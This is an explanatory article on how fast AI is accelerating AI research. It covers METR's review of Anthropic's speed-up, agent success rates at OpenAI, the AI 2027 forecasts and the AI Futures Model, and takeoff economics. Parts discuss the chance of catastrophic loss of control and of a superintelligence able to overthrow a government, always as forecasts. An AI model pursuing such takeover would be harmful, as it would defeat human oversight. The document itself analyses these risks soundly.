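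METR had good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The AI models in that experiment were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is little evidence of AI's effect in 2026. But people's estimates may still be wrong.

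Counts of finished work avoid this problem but have others. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so research did not become eight times faster. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than double what each researcher gets done. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in output and everything else has a weight of two thirds, eight times as much coding multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2. The argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before AI. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the eightfold increase exaggerates the gain. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

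Anthropic also reports that Claude's share of end-to-end research work, done under human supervision, rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter in August. METR's interviews suggest a more modest role for AI, speeding up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life".

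### What Anthropic redacted

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should on a question this important.

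Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If METR is right about the risks, avoiding that is a serious reason to redact. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so its commercial interest favoured redaction too. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

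METR disclosed other limits on its independence. It takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of Anthropic's models, and it notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

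The redactions matter most for the question of whether the acceleration will continue. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found none that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident, since its view changed several times as it learned more. It concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite METR's limited access.

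### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic planned to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time AI enabled it to make two years of research progress in one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

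METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated an increase by a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The company's statement that the increase was "less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate by a narrow margin. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

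METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February Risk Report. It agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which METR believes happened over the following months.

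Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold. The company based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Success rates on real research

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tried to measure how well AI handles the ordinary work of an AI company, which none of the estimates above measures. It estimated how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

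The agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers still value the agents highly. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. In a survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

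Naam finds that agents fail more than one time in five once tasks take longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which has published similar data. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Time horizons predicted from ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long as his figure, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

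If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend in METR's results predicts.

Whether real work is falling behind depends on the success rate we choose. If we fit a curve of the kind METR uses to OpenAI's two figures for March, and another to its two figures for October, the 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 15 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. But the 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest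 that the agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much better at reliably finishing short ones.

METR has also found that AI models make small gains on a real research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so the same gain would have cost them about $3,750. The test predates the latest models.

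### Why benchmarks and real work can differ

Fast progress on benchmarks and slow progress in real work can happen together, partly because companies train models on problems that a computer can check. A model can learn from millions of attempts at writing a program because each one either passes its tests or fails them, but a research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. METR also measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while Naam's data come from company researchers. A specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster, so a five-hour task on METR's scale might take a specialist half an hour.

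AI can also speed up a company's research while failing most of the tasks it attempts alone. Suppose a researcher gives a three-hour task to an agent that succeeds 46% of the time. If she needs 20 minutes to explain the task and check the result, and does the work herself when the agent fails, she will spend about 1 hour 57 minutes on average, so she works about one and a half times as fast. If explaining and checking take two hours, she will spend about 3 hours 37 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task herself. This is why AI may help a great deal with code, which is often quick to test, and very little with work that is hard to judge.

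A similar calculation may explain how staff can feel 12 times as productive when the company is only twice as fast. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. Going faster than that would require AI to take over some of the work people still do, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

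Benchmarks can also miss important progress. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's improvement on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

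## How do forecasters turn measured progress into a date?

The simplest way to get a date is to extend a trend. A forecaster picks a measure of AI's ability, chooses the level at which AI could take over the work in question, and calculates when the trend will reach it. More complex models also account for AI speeding up its own development. Either way, the date depends heavily on the forecaster's guesses about numbers that nobody has measured.

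### A worked extrapolation

In March 2026 METR measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Suppose AI could take over AI research once its time horizon reached a working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours would take 125-fold growth, or about seven doublings.

METR has measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Several later estimates are close to four months. The table gives the date for each doubling time, and for two other targets.

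| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | September 2028 | August 2029 | March 2032 |

All nine dates start from the same measurement, yet they span more than five years. Nobody knows which doubling time will hold. Nobody knows which target is right either, because some research projects take a month, while a senior researcher's judgment may draw on ten years of experience.

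The starting point is uncertain too. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's time horizon was only 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach a working year in April 2029 instead of July 2028.

The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the time horizon on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times that on METR's tasks. Naam finds that the time horizon on real work at OpenAI is about 33 times shorter than benchmark scores predict. Redwood's factor would move the projected date from July 2028 to February 2027, while Naam's would move it to March 2030.

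### *AI 2027* and its critics

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI masters coding in March 2027 and superintelligence follows later that year. Its supporting *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that, by the time such a coder exists, algorithms would improve five times as fast as people alone could improve them.

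Most of the AI 2027 team expected slower progress than their scenario describes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, reports that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and that others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggests treating the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning they saw about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

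One of the project's methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons, giving substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The argument for this curve is that an AI able to do a one-year task may need few new skills to do a two-year task. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who checked the model's equations and code, objected that the curve has little support in theory or data and gives an early date almost regardless of how good AI is today.

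The arithmetic supports the last point. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, the time needed for n doublings is

10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of four months from March 2026, the time horizon reaches a working year in December 2027 and becomes infinite in July 2029. Now suppose the best model in March 2026 could manage only one-minute tasks. It would need 17 doublings instead of 7, but it would still reach a working year in December 2028. Making AI about a thousand times worse delays the forecast by only a year.

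Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, though the two still disagreed about method. Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), he recalls that the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own median was 2030 because he allowed for problems he hadn't thought of.

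In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that moved the median date for full coding automation three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this change more to better modelling than to new evidence. In particular, the project now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The size of the change supports titotal's broader complaint that the original date depended heavily on how the project had built its model.

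The *AI 2027* team also compared its scenario with events, and in August 2026 judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The team judged some predictions clearly wrong. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and in the survey the team used, AI was no more prominent to the public than a year earlier.

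The grade depends on which measures are averaged. Second Thoughts pointed out that an earlier grade of 65% mainly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario's authors themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of software research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's early dates depend on AI speeding up research.

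### Inside the AI Futures Model

The new model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power a company uses for training multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The model converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026 it put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year, and assumed that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

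As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding that AI research requires. This share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Even a perfect coder needs someone to decide which experiments are worth running. The authors call this skill research taste, and they estimate that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. AI's taste also improves with effective compute, at a rate that Kokotajlo puts about 30% higher than Lifland does. There is little data to settle the disagreement, although their co-author Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research questions with checkable answers.

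In the model, more coding labour and better taste in choosing experiments make software more efficient. This raises effective compute, which further improves coding and taste. The supplies of chips and human researchers also grow on their own trends. An August update to the forecast added the time it takes to train a new model before a company can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

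The simulation reaches SAR when AI's coding and research taste together are good enough to replace the human researchers. TED-AI requires further progress, which the forecasters express as a multiple of the gap between a median and a top human professional. They have to guess that multiple.

Each author gives a range for every uncertain number. The program draws a value from each range, simulates the future, and repeats this many times. The median date is the one by which half the simulated futures reach the milestone. Each author then adjusts the result by hand. For example, Halstead's ranges produced a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60% because 70% felt too confident. Lifland makes his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

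### Three ways to date the automated coder

To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters must decide how much effective compute it would need. They originally relied on time horizons, but now say it's unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They also acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, and that this can lead to vastly different dates.

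Another method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and this method extends that trend to a guess at what the leading company would earn when it has an automated coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many of its chips the company uses to serve customers.

The authors prefer a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

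u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, d is the doubling time and t is the time from now. In August, Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part of the uplift above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Other inputs discussed in the paper give very different dates. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and a corrected version of their survey trend gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. With those numbers, the automated coder arrives in May 2027. Kokotajlo takes an approximate lower bound of 1.04 for today's uplift from a METR study. With that figure and his doubling time of five months, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030.

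Kokotajlo was struck that the full model gave him nearly the same date whether he used time horizons, revenue or uplift. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his co-authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The forecasts for an automated coder that Lifland and colleagues published in August show how much the individual forecaster matters.

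| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters had the same model and had discussed the same evidence, but their median dates were more than two years apart. They agreed much more closely on the earliest plausible date than on the latest.

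### The update of 10 November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic overturned these forecasts within three months. METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues combined these figures and concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's test scores, which were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, give a similar result. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace of 1 gives 1.72. The same calculation with the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, gives 1.24 and 2.6.

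A 1.7-fold speed-up applies to the company's overall progress, not just to each employee's productivity, so it is larger than it may sound. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A speed-up of this size would put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the authors had judged AI's speed-up of research to be well behind the scenario.

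The authors then estimated when a SAR would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
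| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Two of the methods each give two dates. The research taste dates differ in whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. For ECI, the December date is based on assuming that staff's reports of AI's help are accurate, and the July date on assuming that AI gave no meaningful help until 12 months ago. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep an intelligence explosion going, which is disputed.

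The methods that extend staff estimates and automation levels leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the date based on their estimates too early. Most of the methods rely on data from the same company, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The forecasters got the February 2027 date by keeping their August model and discarding every simulated future in which AI's speed-up did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations came from the extreme end of the model's predictions, and in them AI had typically matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. This method works only if the model is reliable in its most extreme cases, and METR's result had just given them a reason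 to doubt the model. They investigated why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

Their own forecasts combine these results with judgment. All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They call METR's report the biggest reason for the change. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

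All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters, who had previously been unclear about this, adopted a similar condition in August. Their dates are therefore estimates of what is technically possible.

### Other forecasters' reactions

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that same week. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, on low-confidence data. He pointed to a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about 10 hours. In a year, the share that AI completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40%. The benchmark is useful evidence because freelance jobs are closer to ordinary paid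 work than most coding tests are.

Christiano also argues from mathematics, where he thinks AI made more progress in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he concedes machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. Results in machine learning can also take weeks of training to check, so a sudden jump in mathematics is only modest evidence that one is coming in AI research.

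Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano on his podcast, summarised Christiano's forecast as a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This forecast concerns what AI could do, and an AI that could overthrow a government might never try. In September, according to Infobae, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In the lecture reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that no such number comes from a quantitative model and that each is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

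Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Her use of "naively" suggests a simple extrapolation rather than a full forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that she also called for far more and better evidence, and that even people in AI safety mostly expect the most extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. Cotra and Christiano are married and both refer to METR's work, so their alarm should not count as two independent confirmations of the AI Futures Project's dates.

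Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid progress. But he worries that some have gone too far and now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome instead of a possibility.

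### What the changing dates show

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| With *AI 2027* (2025) | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (automated coder) | May 2031 (automated coder) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (automated coder) | January 2030 (automated coder) |
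| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

Kokotajlo's date for December comes from a later post by the AI Futures Project. Lifland's date is the new model's output with his inputs, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese article on the model.

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. For SAR alone, Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027 between August and November. Kokotajlo's had been around the end of 2028, so it moved by about a year or slightly more.

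Press coverage made the 2025 change look larger than it was. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back from 2027 to 2034. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) objects that such reports compared the year the group had once thought most likely with its new median. The two can differ by years even in a single forecast, because a long tail of late dates pulls the median later without changing the most likely year.

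Forecasts should change with new evidence, so a forecaster who learns that AI research has sped up should move the date earlier. But the changes shouldn't go in a predictable direction, because someone who expects to name an earlier date next month should name it now. The authors' dates have moved both earlier and later, so their record shows no obvious bias of this kind.

The size of the changes shows how imprecise the medians are. In December 2025 the dates moved by years mainly because the forecasters changed their modelling, and in November 2026 they moved by years mainly because of one report on one company. Lifland's August range for an automated coder reflected this imprecision. It ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the arrival of one in late 2027 would not show that his forecast was wrong. Other forecasters' dates are imprecise too. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026),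 one who had put the full automation of AI research at about early 2031 noted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

The dates could soon move again if Anthropic's promised analysis of its own pace supports Toby Ord's estimate of a 1.4-fold increase. AI's contribution would then be a speed-up of about 1.3 times instead of 1.7, which would remove much of the reason for moving the SAR to 2027.

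## How long would it take to get from automated AI research to superintelligence?

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could replace an AI company's researchers, but it would not yet be a superintelligence. The period between the two, known as the takeoff, could last from months to decades. Its length depends mainly on whether AI can improve AI faster than further improvements get harder to find, and on how many chips the research needs. The best-known forecasts put the takeoff at around a year, but they depend on numbers nobody has measured well.

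### The feedback loop

Economists describe research with a simple growth equation, which forecasters have adapted to AI. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets a company train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Then

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

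While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more researchers, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If L grows in proportion to S, we can replace L with S:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

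Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.5. Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the previous one. If the first takes three months, the second takes about 2.4 months and the third 1.9. An infinite series of these doublings would take about 14.5 months, or 4.8 times as long as the first. Software can't become infinitely good, so some limit would stop the process, but it could improve enormously before then.

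If r is instead 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the previous one. If the first takes three months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 4.2. The software keeps improving, but the doublings slow down. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion happens only if r is above 1.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r from the years when people did the research. In those years, software improved at a fairly steady exponential rate while research effort also grew exponentially. The rate could stay steady only if the extra effort exactly offset the growing difficulty of improving software further. In that case, r equals the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of effort.

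*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort and software efficiency both roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. It also lists other estimates of how fast software improves, including 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and tenfold a year overall. If effort tripled each year, those figures would give an r of 0.83 and 2.1. The data therefore don't show whether r is above 1, in which case progress would explode, or below 1, in which case it would fade.

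Eth and Davidson were more confident in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But every estimate of r so far is based on research led by people, and AIs doing the research may have different strengths. The value of r would also eventually fall as software approached its limits.

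### Forecasts of the takeoff

Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the non-profit Forethought, has produced several of the main forecasts. In 2023 he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

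Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, looked at software alone. They ran many simulations with random values for three unknowns: how much automation would speed up software progress at first, how quickly returns would diminish, and how far software could improve before reaching a limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth in that time.

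Three years' worth of progress might not be enough to turn a SAR into a superintelligence, so the 60% is not the chance of a one-year takeoff. The limit on software is also especially speculative. Davidson estimated it by asking people how far software could surpass the human brain's efficiency. When a reader criticised the range in the comments, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely than they are in the simulation.

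Davidson's toy model from November 2026, which gives superintelligence in about a year, in effect assumes that r is above 1. At an r of 1.5, all the doublings would fit into a year if the first took about two and a half months.

*AI 2027* also describes a takeoff of about a year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, however, Lifland counts that year from AI that can automate coding, so the period from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence would be shorter.

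Other forecasters were more doubtful. In 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. They answered before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, so some might now give higher figures.

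### When experiments need chips

A long takeoff is much more likely if AI research needs chips as much as it needs thinking. Researchers test most ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If a company doubled its number of researchers but kept the same chips, it couldn't run twice as many experiments of the same size.

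Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Imagine a company where chips and researchers start out equally important. It then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. Its research output would grow by very different amounts depending on σ:

| σ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
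| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

At a σ of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double output. At a σ of 1 there is no such ceiling, but output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. With a fixed supply of chips, r would therefore have to be above 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and chips. If companies readily switch from one to the other when prices change, σ is high. Their baseline model suggested that chips and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion. But when they accounted for experiments growing along with frontier models, their estimate of σ fell to about zero.

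The two results have opposite implications, and the data on wages and research computing are too poor to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

The choice depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, AI could get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments better, but this would help less if new methods had to be tested at nearly full size. There is some evidence that they do. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that better algorithms have mostly helped large models, improving efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small experiments might therefore miss the most valuable improvements. A company might also get little use out of even a much better algorithm until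 it had enough chips to train a model large enough to benefit.

A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covers only whether AI's thinking can replace human thinking. It explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for training or experiments could prevent an explosion. The model separates efficiency gains, which provide more AI labour per chip, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks in the model are complements, so extra AI workers help little while some essential tasks still need a person.

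Bottlenecks like this may already affect coding. Kwa points out that if coding and other research work are strong complements, the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic could mean coding has become at least 23 times as fast. Researchers would have spent much of the saved time on other work because they needed that more than additional code.

METR did not find a serious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence against an immediate shortage of chips. But people still direct the research there, and a company with 100 times as much research labour might run short of chips much sooner.

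### Is the feedback already strong enough?

The equation with L replaced by S describes the case where AI does all the research. Today AI does only part of it, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the data they used, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

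Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about half, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough.

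The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only human work, one of several inputs to research, so even 9% seems too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The conclusion also depends heavily on r. Keeping their other assumptions and changing only how fast software improves gives these thresholds:

| Software improvement per year | r | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
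|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If software improves tenfold a year, a 9% gain would exceed the threshold. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold again.

METR's findings from Anthropic, published after the paper, make its conclusion less certain but don't overturn it. By October, staff using the company's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, three times the figure for Mythos Preview in April. METR found that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as the usual 15 points a year. At that pace, the company would have gained about 14 points in those six months, and each would have raised productivity by only 8%, if the staff's figures can be trusted. An r of 1 requires roughly 16% per point, which is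 what the staff's figures would imply if scores had risen at the usual pace, for a gain of 7.5 points.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because companies have kept adding chips and using more of them for AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't keep growing at the same rate because it can't exceed 100%, so some of the recent speed-up may be a one-off gain from giving coding agents more chips.

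In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calculation "very loose" and say they cannot exclude "an extended and rapid acceleration". Their result is also about the strength of the feedback today, which could be too weak for an explosion now and become strong enough once AI can do all the research.

### Months or decades

Takeoff could be fast even if r is below 1, because automation could suddenly speed up research at the start. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's estimate that fewer than 100 top researchers may be behind the biggest advances in AI. A company that automated their work could run thousands or millions of copies of the AI doing it.

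Nobody knows how much better software would have to become to turn a SAR into a superintelligence. If it took a thousandfold improvement, or about 10 doublings, the equation would give these takeoff times:

| First doubling takes | Takeoff if r = 1.5 | Takeoff if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 weeks | 6 months |
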